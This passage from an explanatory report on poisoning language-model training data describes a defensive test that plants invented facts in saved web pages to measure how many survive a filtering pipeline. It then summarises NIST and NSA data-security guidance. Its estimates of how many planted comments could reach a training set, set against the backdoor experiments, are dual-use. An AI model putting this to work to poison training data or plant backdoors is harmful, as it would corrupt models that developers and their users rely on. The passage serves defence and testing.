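3. Insert them wherever an attacker could add text, for example as comments and as whole pages. Insert ordinary text in the same places on other copies of the pages.
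4. Run the pipeline and count the surviving documents after each step.
5. Delete the private copy so that the invented facts never reach a real model.

An invented fact is a better marker than a random code, because a pipeline may remove the code but keep the message. In the rewriting test, a search for the trigger would have missed most of the harmful answers that survived. The ordinary text in step 3 shows whether a filter rejects the planted content or that kind of page in general.

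The number of test documents limits how precisely defenders can measure the survival rate. If 110 of 2,000 documents survive, the survival rate is 5.5%, give or take about one percentage point. If none survive, the true rate could still be as high as 0.15%. At that rate, an attacker who posted 200,000 comments would get about 300 of them into the training set, more than the 250 documents in the backdoor experiments.

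Steps that compare documents need the full collection, since a small sample contains fewer duplicates. The developer should repeat the test after every pipeline change, because a single extraction setting can determine whether comments stay in the data.

The test has limits that more documents would not fix. It does not measure how many websites would accept the planted text, because the developer inserts it directly into saved pages. It covers only the kinds of poison the developer thought of. The developer would also have to train a model on the surviving text to find out its effect.

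### Official guidance

NIST's current taxonomy (Vassilev et al., March 2025) is voluntary guidance. NIST warned when it released the previous edition in January 2024 that no foolproof defence existed, partly because training datasets are far too large for people to monitor and filter.

On 22 May 2025, the U.S. National Security Agency released more specific advice in *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance announced by CISA. The international partners were cybersecurity agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025). CISA addressed the guidance to defence contractors, federal agencies, and the owners and operators of national security systems and critical infrastructure.

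The NSA's guidance on AI data security covers the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and data drift, which is gradual change in the data a system receives. ADMIN Magazine's *NSA Releases New Guidance for AI Data Security* reports that the guidance sets out ten steps, starting with checks that sources are reliable and accurate. It also recommends tracking provenance, using trusted infrastructure, and verifying trusted revisions with digital signatures, according to CDO Magazine's *NSA Releases AI Data Security Guidelines for Defense and Critical Systems* (2025).

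This advice is easiest to follow for an organization that gets its data from a few known suppliers. A developer who collects billions of web pages cannot check each source by hand, and most pages have no signature to verify. The developer can sign the dataset after collecting it, but this only reveals later tampering, not poison that was already on the pages.
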